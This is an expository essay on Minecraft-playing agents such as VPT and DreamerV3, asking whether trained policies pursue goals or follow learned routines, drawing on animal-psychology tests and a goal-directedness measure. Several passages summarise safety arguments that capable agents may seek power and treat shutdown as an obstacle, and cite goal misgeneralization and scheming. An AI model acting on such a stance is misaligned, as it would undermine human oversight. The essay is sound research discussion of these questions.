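# Minecraft-playing agents as tests of long-horizon, open-ended goal pursuit

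## The game, its crafting chain and the agents under test

Minecraft is a video game in which a player gathers raw materials from a landscape of cubic blocks and turns them into tools, buildings and simple machines. The Swedish company Mojang released the full version in 2011, and it has since outsold every other video game. AI researchers began using it as a test bed in the second half of the 2010s, largely because its tasks are long. An experienced player starting with nothing takes around 20 minutes to get a diamond, using tens of thousands of keystrokes and mouse movements. The rules of the game enforce the order of the steps, and the player has never seen the terrain before.

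Several trained agents can now do this at least some of the time, but success alone doesn't show that they are pursuing a goal. An agent might seek iron because it needs iron to get diamonds, and try another way when the usual one fails. Or it might have learned a long routine in which each familiar sight triggers the next action, whether or not that action still helps it get diamonds. The difference matters to AI safety researchers, who disagree about whether machine learning produces goal-directed agents by default. Minecraft lets them watch a trained network act over thousands of steps and then see how it responds when they change the conditions.

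### Survival mode

The agents all play in survival mode, where the player starts with nothing. The game generates each world from a random number, so a new world is nearly always unfamiliar. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023), which introduced the agent DreamerV3, describes a world of one-metre blocks with about 30 kinds of creature and more than 350 crafting recipes. The land is divided into biomes, regions with their own terrain and plants, such as forest, desert, tundra and ocean. The biome affects how soon a player finds wood. In a forest the nearest tree is a few paces away, while a player who starts on a bare shore may have to swim across a lake to reach one.

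To break a block, the player points at it and holds down the attack button. The block, or an item it yields, then goes into the inventory, which has a limited number of slots. The player crafts new items by arranging existing ones in a grid. The inventory screen has a small grid for simple items, but tools need the larger grid of a crafting table, which the player must first make and place. A furnace, which the player must also make and place, burns fuel to smelt ore into metal.

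Hostile creatures appear at night and in dark caves, among them the creeper, which sneaks up and explodes. Players also drown, starve, fall off cliffs and walk into lava. A player who dies drops everything in the inventory and reappears near the starting point. The dropped items vanish after five minutes, so one mistake deep in a mine can lose everything gathered on the trip.

Minecraft has no required objective, and players may farm or build castles instead of looking for diamonds. Researchers picked the diamond as a goal because it is rare and obtaining one takes a long series of steps.

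### From log to diamond pickaxe

Pickaxes are central to the crafting chain. According to the Minecraft wiki on Fandom, the basic recipe for a pickaxe of any ordinary material is two sticks and three units of that material, which can be wood, stone, metal or diamond. Pickaxes made of better materials can collect more kinds of block, so each pickaxe makes it possible to collect the material for the next.

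The player starts by hitting a tree until it drops a log. Logs make planks, and planks make sticks and a crafting table. At the table, the player makes a wooden pickaxe from three planks and two sticks. The player needs this pickaxe to get cobblestone from stone, since breaking stone by hand yields nothing. Three pieces of cobblestone go into a stone pickaxe and eight into a furnace. The game reference entry *Stone Pickaxe* lists iron ore among the blocks this tool can mine and diamond among those it cannot. So the player has to find iron ore, smelt it in the furnace with coal or wood as fuel, and make an iron pickaxe from three ingots and two sticks. The player needs the iron pickaxe to collect diamonds, which lie near the bottom of the world, where caves and lava are common. Three diamonds and two sticks make the diamond pickaxe.

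The best human timings come from *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, a 2022 OpenAI paper by Baker, Akkaya and colleagues, who hired contractors to play and recorded how long proficient players took. Each step in the table is one action, at 20 actions per second.

| Item | Median human time | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| Crafting table | 50 seconds | about 970 |
| Wooden tools | 1.2 minutes | about 1,390 |
| Stone tools | 2.3 minutes | about 2,790 |
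| Diamond pickaxe | more than 20 minutes | more than 24,000 |

The last row is a lower bound. Fewer than half of the contractors' 20-minute sessions produced a diamond pickaxe, so the true median is unknown, and 24,000 is the number of actions in a full session at 20 actions per second. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) gives the same 20 minutes and 24,000 actions as the human average for an easier task, collecting one diamond.

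The crafting steps are spaced very unevenly. A good player has stone tools after roughly a tenth of the time, but Baker and colleagues note that people often need more than 10,000 actions to find a diamond once they have the iron pickaxe. A run of 24,000 steps therefore contains perhaps a dozen crafting decisions, most of them early, followed by a long search underground, so the task demands less planning than its length suggests.

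Still, a player benefits from planning ahead. The furnace and every pickaxe need a crafting table, so a player who goes underground must carry the table, remember where it is or bring wood for another. Every pickaxe also needs sticks, which are made from wood that the player can't gather in a mine. Five logs are enough for the entire chain, but a player who gathers only enough for the next item will have to return to the surface for more.

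### Policies, rewards and imitation

Training produces an agent's policy, a neural network that takes in what the agent observes, usually the image on the screen, and gives a probability for each possible action. The program then picks an action according to those probabilities. Each such step normally covers a twentieth of a second of game time. An episode is one attempt, from a fresh start until the agent dies or reaches a time limit.

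Researchers train policies in two main ways. The first, behavioral cloning, trains the network to predict what recorded players did. If o₁ to oₜ are the screen images up to step t, and aₜ is the action the player then took, training adjusts the policy π to minimize the sum of −log π(aₜ | o₁, …, oₜ) over all the recordings. This makes the players' actual choices as probable as possible. The sum has no term for obtaining diamonds or for the purpose of any action. If players tend to open the inventory just after collecting logs, the network learns to do the same.

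Reinforcement learning needs no recordings. The agent plays, the environment gives it a number called a reward when something desirable happens, and training raises the probability of the actions that brought more reward. But a policy that never receives a reward has nothing to learn from, and rewards in Minecraft can be very hard to reach by chance. Freeing a single log takes 60 consecutive attack steps under human controls, even with the tree already in front of the player. Baker and colleagues put the chance of doing this by pressing buttons at random at one half to the power of 60, less than one in a billion billion.

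Designers therefore reward intermediate items as well as the final one. *MineRL Diamond 2021 Competition* (Kanervisto, Milani and colleagues, 2022) describes a scheme that gives a reward of 1 for a log, 2 for planks and so on up to 256 for an iron pickaxe and 1,024 for the diamond, each once per episode. DreamerV3 received a reward of 1 for each of 12 milestones. These rewards make the task learnable, but they also make the results harder to interpret, because an agent that has been rewarded for collecting iron has reason to collect it whether or not it serves a further goal.

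### Two kinds of interface

The agents differ in what they must do to craft something, and this affects every success rate in the field.

Some agents use the same controls as human players. Baker and colleagues' agent, called VPT after its training method, uses a mouse and the game's ordinary keys. To make a wooden pickaxe, it has to place the crafting table, open it, and move planks and sticks into the correct cells with the cursor. With 20 buttons and 11 possible mouse movements along each axis, it has over 120 million possible combinations at every step, though many are pointless, such as walking forward and backward at once. The policy sees only a shrunken image of the screen, so it has to look there to find out what it is carrying.

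Other agents have much simpler controls. In the MineRL competitions, one command crafts the pickaxe if the ingredients are in the inventory and the agent is looking at a crafting table. Kanervisto and colleagues remark that a programmer could handle it with "a single if-then statement". DreamerV3 also crafts by command. Its designers adopted an easier block-breaking setting from earlier work because a policy that samples each action afresh has trouble keeping a button pressed. They also gave the policy an exact count of every item it holds and the highest count of each so far in the episode, so it can identify the milestones it has passed without having to remember them.

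| | MineRL 2021 | VPT, reinforcement learning | DreamerV3 | Dreamer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observes | 64×64 image, inventory | 128×128 image | 64×64 image, inventory, health, hunger, breath | 640×360 image |
| Crafts by | command | mouse and menus | command | mouse and menus |
| Time limit | 15 minutes | 10 minutes | 30 minutes | 60 minutes |
| Final target | diamond | diamond pickaxe | diamond | diamond |

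The consequences of death also differ. Death ends the episode in the MineRL competitions and for DreamerV3. In VPT's environment, the agent drops its belongings, reappears near the start and keeps playing with its memory of the episode intact, so it has a chance to recover.

Directly comparing success rates across these columns means very little. DreamerV3 obtained diamonds in 0.4 percent of episodes and Dreamer 4 in 0.7 percent, but they performed different tasks. Dreamer 4 had twice the time, crafted through the game's own menus and learned without playing the game, while DreamerV3 crafted by command after 100 million steps of practice.

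The simplified interface is still a legitimate test because it removes the mouse work but keeps the order of the crafting chain, so the agent still needs stone before iron. It can even help in studying goal pursuit, since a failure is less likely to come from poor mouse control and is therefore easier to interpret. Success is more impressive with the human interface, however.

### From Malmo to Dreamer 4

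This research began with Malmo, a free version of Minecraft that Microsoft released for AI experiments in 2016. MineRL, a set of training environments built on Malmo, became the basis for three annual competitions from 2019 to 2021, in which entrants had to train an agent to obtain a diamond. *Retrospective Analysis of the 2019 MineRL Competition on Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Milani, Topin and colleagues, 2020) describes the first. The organizers supplied recordings of human play and capped training in the game at 8 million steps, about 110 hours. For the final round, they retrained every entry themselves with altered controls and block textures the teams had never seen, to keep people from tuning their methods to one version of the game. More than 1,000 people registered. No team obtained a diamond, but the best agent reached the iron stage.

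The 2020 organizers also scrambled the observations and actions so that no human could read them, which made it hard to write game knowledge into the code. In 2021 they kept those restrictions for a research track and opened a second track where almost anything was allowed. The second track produced the first diamonds of the series. The team WinOrGoHome gave its agent 20 hand-picked actions and a more elaborate reward scheme, trained it on 2.5 billion frames of play, and got 21 diamonds in 100 episodes. The best average score in the research track was 76.97. An episode that collected everything up to the stone pickaxe and furnace, and nothing more, would have earned 99.

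Team X3, the runner-up in the open track, wrote its agent's behavior by hand as a fixed tree of rules and used learning only for chopping trees. Kanervisto and colleagues report that this agent made an iron pickaxe in 70 percent of runs and found a diamond in 10 percent. A diamond on its own is therefore weak evidence of goal pursuit, since a mostly hand-written routine can sometimes get one, at least when crafting takes one command.

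VPT followed in 2022. It learned first from internet videos of people playing and then from reward, and was the first agent to craft a diamond pickaxe. MineDojo, from the same year, shifted the focus from a single target to a benchmark of thousands of tasks, many of them creative. In 2023, DreamerV3 obtained diamonds without human recordings; *Nature* published the work in 2025 as *Mastering Diverse Control Tasks through World Models*. Dreamer 4, which Google DeepMind researchers presented in September 2025, instead learned to obtain diamonds using only recordings.

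Many recent Minecraft agents use a language model to plan. Voyager (2023), for example, acts through scripts that provide ready-made high-level actions. Such agents are useful comparisons for the trained policies, but a language model's training text already covers Minecraft's recipes, so a sensible plan from one is poor evidence about what training to act produces by itself.

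## How a pursued goal can be told apart from a learned routine

Some AI safety researchers expect training on long tasks to produce agents that pursue goals and therefore seek anything that helps achieve them, including money, computing power and ways to avoid shutdown. Others expect it to produce many habits, each tied to the kind of situation where it worked in the past. To decide between the two views, researchers have to find situations where a goal and a habit would lead to different behavior.

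### The argument that long tasks require goals

In *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*, Nate Soares (2023) argues that a long task in a large, unfamiliar world brings obstacles that nobody could have prepared the system for. If each obstacle sent the system off toward something else, it would rarely finish, so a system that finishes reliably must keep returning to the same target. Soares calls this wanting "in the behaviorist sense", which implies nothing about feelings or inner workings. Nobody would say that an ordinary blender wants to blend apples, but people might if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry and filled itself with apples.

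Soares expects the target to differ from the one the designers chose. Evolution favored early humans who left many descendants, but those humans wanted good meals, warm nights and admiring friends, and their descendants invented birth control. He also expects a system that has become good at getting around obstacles to treat an attempt to shut it down as another obstacle.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith makes a more cautious case in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). He defines agentic planning as making and carrying out plans, in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world. He expects it mainly because it's useful, especially in new environments that leave little room for trial and error. It could also appear without anyone intending it. A network trained only to predict text might learn to plan internally if planning improved its predictions. Something similar could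 happen to a network trained to predict Minecraft players, since a player's next move is easier to predict if the player's goal is known.

Carlsmith's own doubts apply to Minecraft. AlphaStar, an AI system that plays the strategy game StarCraft, carries out complex strategies over long games, yet Carlsmith considers it an open question whether it acts in light of long-term consequences. People often argue that an AI will need a certain ability for a task because humans use it, but he calls the track record of such arguments "quite poor".

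### The argument that training produces habits

The opposing argument is based on how rewards change a network during training. Suppose a policy faces a tree, keeps attacking, gets a log and receives a reward. The update makes the network more likely to attack the next time something brown and upright fills the middle of the screen. This doesn't require the network to represent the reward, diamonds or anything else in the future. Over millions of updates, the network could acquire thousands of such responses, each producing the cue for the next.

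A high score doesn't show what a policy pursues, or whether it pursues anything. Training favors whatever scores highest, but it favors everything that regularly accompanies the reward just as strongly. If an agent gets its reward only for picking up a diamond, training also favors digging near the bottom of the world and walking toward pale blue specks. This weakens the argument that training should produce a planner because a planner should outscore a collection of habits.

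This argument shows only that a policy needn't pursue its reward, and the policy might still pursue logs or diamonds. Some skeptics make the stronger prediction that AI systems will complete long tasks without any goal that carries over from one situation to another, which needs experimental support.

The two pictures can also describe different stages of the same training run. In a later report, *Scheming AIs* (2023), Carlsmith imagines a system that begins as "a tangled mess of local heuristics" and competing impulses. These are enough for it to do well for much of training, but it later comes to pursue something more coherent, perhaps when it reflects on what it wants. He doubts that this has to happen, because some people do difficult work with little interest in such reflection.

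Whether a task can distinguish a pursued goal from a learned routine depends largely on how surprising the task is. Soares has in mind a world that keeps producing new kinds of obstacle. Minecraft's terrain is new in every episode, but its recipes stay the same, and each finished item appears in the inventory, where it can cue the next step. A policy could complete much of a long task with rules such as "when holding a stone pickaxe, dig toward iron ore". Finding such rules inside the network wouldn't show that the agent lacks a goal, because, as Carlsmith notes, all complex thinking consists of simple if-then steps at some level. Observing what the agent does when its usual rules stop working is more informative.

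### Goals as a tool for prediction

The philosopher Daniel Dennett offered a way to discuss a machine's goals without first deciding whether it has a mind. *Intentional Systems* (Dennett, 1971) describes three ways to predict a chess computer's next move. An engineer could work it out from the physical state of the circuits (the physical stance). A programmer could follow the program and assume that every part works as designed (the design stance). An opponent, who usually can't do either, assumes that the computer has certain information and goals, such as checkmate, and works out the most rational move (the intentional stance). Dennett regards the choice among the three as practical and sees no contradiction in switching between them.

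On this view, a Minecraft agent pursues diamonds to the extent that assuming so helps people predict what it will do. In ordinary play, the assumption adds little. Someone who assumes the agent wants a diamond expects it to make a stone pickaxe after a wooden one, but so does someone who has only noted the order of events in a few earlier episodes. Their predictions differ if the agent finds an iron pickaxe on the ground. The first observer expects it to skip ahead and look for diamonds, while the second expects it to carry on chopping wood.

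### Tests from animal psychology

Psychologists have long faced the same problem with rats. A rat might press a lever because it expects food, or because the sight of the lever has come to trigger the movement. *Hierarchical Action Control* (Balleine and Dezfouli, 2019) calls an action goal-directed if it responds to changes both in the value of its outcome and in whether the action still causes that outcome.

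The test for value is called outcome devaluation. In a 1981 experiment by Adams and Dickinson, rats learned to press a lever for one food while a different food arrived regardless of what they did. The experimenters then took the rats away from the lever and made one of the foods repellent to them. In a later test that delivered no food, the rats pressed less if the repellent food was the one they had earned by pressing. They can't have learned this from the results of pressing, because pressing no longer produced any food.

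Experimenters test whether an animal knows what its action causes by changing the connection between the action and its outcome. *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals* describes the usual method, contingency degradation, in which food starts to arrive whether or not the animal presses a lever. Animals that have kept track of what their pressing achieves then press less.

Animals that perform alike in training can give opposite results on these tests. In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice* (Manusky, Green and colleagues, 2026), mice learned to press a lever for a flavored drink. One group then practiced for two days, and another for seven, on a schedule that rewarded presses at irregular intervals. Before the test, each mouse drank its fill of either the flavor it had worked for or a different one. The two-day mice pressed much less after filling up on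 the flavor they had worked for, whereas the seven-day mice pressed about equally either way. The researchers then had the drink arrive every 20 seconds without a press, but each press restarted the wait. The seven-day mice pressed more than the two-day mice and so got fewer drinks.

If overtraining made networks inflexible, as it did the mice, the most heavily trained Minecraft agents would be the most likely to follow a routine. The analogy is loose, though, because suppressing activity in one brain region, the dorsolateral striatum, made the overtrained mice flexible again, and a policy has no obvious counterpart to that region.

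Devaluation is also hard to apply in Minecraft. The training algorithm uses the reward, but a frozen policy never receives it. If a researcher set the reward for diamonds to zero after training, even a perfect planner would keep digging. With a language-model agent, the researcher can announce that the outcome is now worthless, which is one of two methods that *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (2026) describes. An agent that sees only the game screen can't take in such an announcement, but researchers can still change what an action causes by altering a recipe or by giving the agent an item that it would normally have to make.

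This kind of change is also the more demanding test. *Predictive representations* (2024) explains that an agent can pass a devaluation test without planning if it has learned a successor representation, a stored estimate of which states tend to follow from which. The value of a state s is then

V(s) = Σ M(s, s′) R(s′)

where R(s′) is the reward in state s′, and M(s, s′) is the number of future visits to s′ that the agent expects from s, with later visits counting for less. If diamonds become worthless, R changes and every value that depends on diamonds falls at once. But if a recipe changes, M still describes the old route, and the agent will follow it until experience corrects the estimate. Planning with an up-to-date model of the recipes would avoid this mistake.

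Failing one of these tests doesn't prove that an action is a habit. Balleine and Dezfouli point out that an animal may be confused or forgetful, or may have trouble connecting what it knows with what it wants. The devaluation may also have failed. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, suspected that this had happened in earlier experiments where people kept working for a food after eating plenty of it, perhaps because some wanted to save it for later. In a new experiment with 107 students, the researchers used money and turned one of the outcomes into a loss. Far fewer participants now looked habitual, and those who did were more likely to have misunderstood the instructions.

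Changing a Minecraft recipe has the same weakness if the agent can't find out about the change. If nothing on the screen shows that the recipe for a pickaxe is different, an observer would learn very little from watching the agent try the old one, since a human player would do the same.

### A numerical measure

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turn Dennett's idea into a formula. They ask how much better an observer can predict a policy's actions by assuming that it pursues a certain goal than by guessing at random. They call the result maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. For a policy π and a utility function U, which gives each outcome a score, it is

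MEG(π, U) = max over π′ of E[ Σₜ ( log π′(aₜ | sₜ) − log(1/N) ) ]

Here aₜ is the action π takes at step t, sₜ is the information it has then, and N is the number of possible actions. E is the average over the situations π encounters. The π′ are model policies, one for each level of success an agent could have at U, and each is as random as that level of success allows. The formula uses the model policy that best predicts π.

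In the worked example, a mouse starts in the middle of a corridor and can see whether the cheese is to its left or right, which are equally likely. It moves toward the cheese 80 percent of the time. The best model policy matches that rate, and the average log probability it assigns to the mouse's moves is 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2, or about −0.50. Random guessing gives log 0.5, or about −0.69. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for a single choice between two options, and one that ignored the cheese would score zero. A mouse that always ran away from the cheese would also score 0.69, because the formula measures how reliably the mouse's behavior depends on the cheese, regardless of whether the mouse gets it.

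Because the model policies cover every level of success, a clumsy agent can still score above zero. The score also depends on the goal's difficulty. In a 4-by-10 grid world, MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the goal area and found that the score for that goal fell, even for optimal policies. When many kinds of behavior would succeed, success is weak evidence that the agent was aiming for the goal. Reliably getting a diamond is therefore stronger evidence than reliably getting a log, because a diamond is harder to get by accident.

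In its present form, the measure can't settle the dispute about Minecraft. It needs many trial policies run in the environment, and MacDermott and colleagues warn that the calculation may be intractable in complex settings. They tried it only in the small grid world, where an agent has far fewer actions to choose from than VPT does. More fundamentally, the score describes behavior only in the situations where it was measured. A hand-written script that reliably went for diamonds could score highly in ordinary worlds and then fail after a single recipe change. The researchers suggest that interventions might separate true goals from spurious ones, the same remedy the psychologists use.

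### When two goals coincide in training

The standard example of an agent whose success hid the wrong goal comes from CoinRun, a simple platform game in which the player runs and jumps from left to right to reach a coin. Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, so getting the coin also meant getting to the end. When they put the coin somewhere else, the agent often ran past it and carried on to the end of the level, jumping over the obstacles as skillfully as before.

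*Interpretability in Action* (Jucys, Adamopoulos and colleagues, 2024) defines goal misgeneralization as competently pursuing an unintended goal in a novel situation. It applies the term to a VPT agent that attacked a villager, apparently mistaking it for a tree. The definition requires competence, so it excludes an agent that merely breaks down, for example by freezing or running in circles. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith gives the example of a system that is rewarded for getting gold coins and learns to want anything made of gold. Where gold cupcakes are easier to find than coins, it collects cupcakes and its reward falls.

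The term "goal misgeneralization" assumes that the agent has a goal, and the CoinRun result doesn't quite show that. An agent trying to reach the end of the level would run there, but so would one that had only learned to run right and jump over obstacles. A researcher could tell these apart by moving the end of the level to the left, since an agent trying to reach it would turn around.

### When the means earn a reward too

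Milestone rewards for intermediate items complicate this distinction, because designers who use them deliberately mix what people want for its own sake with what they want as a means to something else. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy observe in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that reward functions often mix the two.

An agent might chop down a tree for any of three reasons. It might want the log to make a pickaxe. It might want the log for its own sake, because it was rewarded for collecting logs throughout training. Or seeing a tree might simply trigger the chopping. Only the first agent has a subgoal in the usual sense, but all three collect logs and, if training went well, go on to make the pickaxe.

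The formal measure also has this problem. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if an agent's actions affect an outcome only through an intermediate state, the agent scores at least as high for pursuing that state as for pursuing the outcome. An agent that is perfect at finding diamonds can therefore score at least as high for pursuing the things it needs along the way as for pursuing diamonds.

Removing the milestone rewards would help, but it wouldn't remove the ambiguity. Reinforcement learning also strengthens actions that come well before a reward, so chopping wood can become a habit even if only the diamond is rewarded. Counting logs doesn't help much, because a routine can include chopping the usual number. An agent that chopped fewer logs when it started with a few spare planks would be stronger evidence of a goal.

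The clearest test is to give the agent a task for which it doesn't need wood, such as collecting a diamond when it already has an iron pickaxe. If it normally collects wood only as a means to the diamond, it should walk past the trees and start digging. If it chops anyway, it may be pursuing wood for its own sake or following a routine. Blocking its path to a tree can help distinguish the two. An agent pursuing wood should look for another way to reach the tree, while one that only reacts to trees may keep attacking from where it stands or stop once the tree is out of view.

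An agent trained only by behavioral cloning never received a reward for collecting logs, but it presents a similar difficulty. The players in its training recordings gathered wood for a reason, and the network may have learned something about that reason or only the usual order of their actions.

### Missing skill and borrowed goals

An agent may have a goal and still fail to reach it. Carlsmith imagines an AI that tries to make money on the stock market but loses it because it was wrong about a share price. Likewise, a Minecraft agent that drops an ingredient in the wrong cell of the crafting grid may be trying to make a pickaxe but controlling the mouse poorly. Researchers can check for this by testing the skill separately. If an agent can't make a stone pickaxe with the cobblestone, the sticks and an open crafting table in front of it, its failure to replace a broken one isn't evidence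 about its goals.

An agent's goals can also come from instructions. Carlsmith notes that a system may plan well when given a task but otherwise have no objectives of its own. An agent that fetches wool or dirt, whichever it is told to fetch, can organize its behavior around a target, which is a large part of what Soares means by wanting. But it has shown no sign of a target that would persist after the instruction ends. MacDermott and colleagues would measure such an agent fairly by including the instruction in the goal, as in "obtain whatever the instruction names", because it would look aimless if scored only on diamonds.

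The table sets out what to expect from an agent that has the necessary skills and can see that something has changed. Real agents may fall between the columns, for example by replacing a lost tool but failing to adapt to a new recipe.

| Situation | Flexible goal pursuit | Learned routine |
|---|---|---|
| Free play | Different starts and different means lead to the same outcome | Common activities in their usual order, changing with whatever is in view |
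| New target | Gathers what the new target needs and skips the rest | Begins with the usual steps, and succeeds mainly when the target resembles something from training |
| Altered recipe | Looks for the new ingredient and stops collecting the old one | Keeps collecting the old ingredient and trying the old recipe |
| Setback, such as a lost pickaxe | Replaces what is missing, then continues from there | Carries on as if nothing had happened, gets stuck, or starts again from the first log |

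## What the video-trained imitator does when left to play freely

Free play is the easiest of these situations to set up. Researchers put a trained agent in a new world, give it no instruction or reward, and count what it collects. The VPT foundation model suits this test because it was trained only by imitation, so any consistent direction in its play came from the players it copied.

### From unlabeled video to a policy

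Minecraft players have uploaded an enormous amount of video, but behavioral cloning also needs their keypresses and mouse movements, which the videos don't include. Baker and colleagues trained a second network, called an inverse dynamics model, to infer these from the images.

Contractors hired through a freelancing site earned $20 an hour to play survival mode as they normally would while a modified copy of the game recorded the screen and every action. Some also did sessions in which they only chopped wood. The inverse dynamics model was trained on 1,962 hours of these recordings. It takes in 128 consecutive frames, or 6.4 seconds of play, and infers the action at each frame from what comes before and after it. On recordings it had not trained on, it got 90.6 percent of keypresses right and accounted for 97 percent of the variance in mouse movement.

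The team searched for terms such as "minecraft survival for beginners" and found about 270,000 hours of video. Much of it showed the player's face, a channel logo or a different game mode, so the team trained a filter on 8,800 hand-labeled images and kept the clean segments, about 70,000 hours. The inverse dynamics model labeled those segments, and a policy with 0.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) learned to imitate the play in the labeled video. Training went through the data 30 times and took about nine days on 720 graphics processors.

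The policy is trained with the usual cloning loss, Σₜ −log π(aₜ | o₁, …, oₜ), but each action aₜ is drawn from the inverse dynamics model's prediction, p(aₜ | o₁, …, o_T), where o_T is the last frame of the video. The inverse dynamics model can therefore use frames after step t to infer aₜ, while the policy has to predict it from the frames up to t.

This difference makes the first job much easier. Suppose the inventory is closed in one frame and open in the next. A network given both frames can infer that the player pressed the inventory key, but a network given only the first has to predict whether the player will press it, which depends on what the player is trying to do. OpenAI made the same point when it announced VPT, writing that predicting the next action "requires inferring what the person wants to do". In the team's comparison, inferring past actions took about a hundredth as much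 data as predicting the next one.

The 90.6 percent figure should be treated with some caution because overall accuracy can hide failures on rare actions, as Pillai, Prashnani and colleagues (2026) warn in *Pixels to Keys*, and crafting depends on rare actions such as opening the inventory. Still, poor labels probably don't explain much of VPT's behavior. Baker and colleagues trained inverse dynamics models on different amounts of contractor play and cloned a policy from each model's labels. The policies crafted nothing unless the labeling model had trained on at least 10 hours of play, and they needed labels from a model trained on at least 50 hours to craft a table. Beyond 100 hours, which would have cost about $2,000, the policies improved little or not at all.

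Other groups have since applied the approach to other games. *D2E* (2025) trained an inverse dynamics model to label play from many different games. *NitroGen* (2026) cloned a policy from 40,000 hours of video covering more than 1,000 games, but as *Cortex* (2026) points out, it read the actions from controller displays that some players show on screen.

### An hour with no instructions

The foundation model played 2,500 episodes of 60 minutes (72,000 steps) each. It chopped down trees, made planks from the logs and sometimes made a crafting table from the planks. It also made sticks, picked flowers and turned them into dye, killed zombies, hunted animals, ate berries and mushrooms, and found villages and took rare items from their chests. It could swim and cross rough ground. It had also learned pillar jumping, in which a player rises on a column by repeatedly jumping and placing a block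 underfoot.

The imitator rarely got far along the crafting chain. It averaged 0.19 crafting tables per episode, while the contractors averaged 5.44 in the same time. That is one table in about five hours of play, and at least four in five episodes must have ended without one. It never made a tool, though the hour-long episodes gave it plenty of time.

People often make a new crafting table to save carrying the old one, so an agent need not match the contractors' 5.44. The lack of tools is more informative, because an agent that wanted better equipment should have ended up with a pickaxe from many different starting points. The foundation model instead did the sorts of things players often do in similar surroundings, as we would expect from a learned routine.

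A short memory may contribute to this. *Spatial Reasoning and Planning for Deep Embodied Agents* (2024) notes that the policy takes in 128 past frames, or 6.4 seconds, the same as the inverse dynamics model. This isn't a strict limit, because the network can carry over some information from earlier frames. The bar at the bottom of the screen also shows some of what the agent is holding. Still, a human player in a forest remembers coming for wood to make a pickaxe, while the policy may have little information beyond the trees and the items in that bar.

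### The do-nothing problem

Early versions of the policy mostly stood still. Doing nothing is also the most common human action in the recordings, accounting for 35 percent of steps, because players pause to think, wait for something to finish or step away from the game. The early policies frequently did nothing on more than 95 percent of steps.

Baker and colleagues don't settle on a cause, but researchers who work on cloning know a similar fault as the copycat problem. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) found that cloned policies with access to past observations tended to repeat their own last action. At 20 steps per second, a player who is standing still will almost certainly be standing still at the next step, so predicting no change is very accurate. The recorded player eventually moves again, but in live play the agent bases its next prediction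 on its own pause, and nothing interrupts it. *Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction* (2022) adds that the agent can perform badly even when the loss is low on both training and validation data, so the problem can't be detected from those figures.

Another cause was that the team's first design decided on each button independently. If half the players in some situation move forward and attack, and the other half move left and drop an item, the best such a policy can do is press each of the four buttons half the time. It then presses none of them on one step in 16, although no player did that. The final design treats most button combinations as single choices.

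The main remedy was to delete idle frames from the training data, which raised every crafting rate. Deleting only runs of three or more idle frames worked best, but the team discovered this only after training its largest models with all idle frames removed. The foundation model's constant activity therefore comes partly from this editing and should not be mistaken for drive. *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act* (2026) describes a related fault in robots, which it calls unintended task execution. One remedy it tests is to add training examples in which the instruction specifies no task and the correct response is to hold still.

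Deleting pauses can also remove useful behavior, because waiting is sometimes the right thing to do. In *CrafterDojo*, Park, Cho and Ahn (2025) applied VPT's method to Crafter, a two-dimensional game modeled on Minecraft. About half of the steps in their demonstrations were idle. They removed short pauses and steps spent asleep but kept waits of 20 steps or more, since a player may be sheltering from monsters. Their imitator scored 97.7 out of 100 with this filtering and 95.5 without any, so training on idle steps doesn't always make an imitator stand still.

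### Imitating a narrower group of players

Baker and colleagues next trained the foundation model further on two smaller sets of recordings. They trained the early-game model on the first five minutes of videos whose accompanying text included phrases such as "new world" or "episode 1". For the second set, they asked contractors to build a simple house within 10 minutes of entering a new world. Many contractors spent the first two minutes making a wooden pickaxe and then mined stone for better tools.

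The table shows the increase over the foundation model's rate for each item.

| | Early-game videos | House building |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | about 3,000 hours | about 420 hours |
| Source of the actions | inverse dynamics model | recorded directly |
| Logs | 4.3 times | 7 times |
| Planks | 6.1 times | 59 times |
| Crafting tables | 2.5 times | 213 times |
| All crafting | 5.5 times | 59 times |
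| New items | none | wooden and stone tools |

Training on early-game videos improved the foundation model's existing abilities but added no new ones. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports the VPT team's view that the early-game model tended more strongly toward basic gathering and crafting than the broad model. This made it a better starting point for later reinforcement learning.

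The house-building recordings had a far greater effect than the early-game videos, possibly because the players shared a purpose. But the recordings also had true action labels and came from the same game software that the researchers used for testing, whereas the early-game videos had neither advantage. The comparison doesn't separate the effects of these three factors.

The model also picked up more of the players' purpose from one set of recordings than from the other. The contractors gathered wood and made tools in order to build a house. The model learned the gathering and toolmaking much better than the building, and OpenAI says it only "sometimes" built shelters, which were rudimentary. Lack of skill could explain this as well as lack of a goal, because houses vary more than pickaxes and take many more blocks.

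The model also made an unusual number of crafting tables. If the increase applies to the earlier rate of 0.19, it made about 40 an hour, more than seven times as many as the contractors in ordinary play. An agent that made tables in order to craft tools would have little use for so many. The model might have been responding to planks in its inventory, or repeatedly replaying the opening minutes of the recordings. More mundanely, it could have wandered off and no longer had its last table's location in memory, or it could have turned a whole stack of planks into tables with one click, which the game allows. Counting how often the model used a table that was already nearby would help distinguish these explanations, but Baker and colleagues report only totals.

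### Skill that free play doesn't reveal

Baker and colleagues compared the 0.5-billion-parameter model with versions of 248 million and 71 million parameters. In free play, the 71-million version crafted the most and made a few wooden tools, which the largest never made, although the largest was the best at predicting the actions in internet videos. After all three had trained on the house-building recordings, the order reversed and the largest crafted the most.

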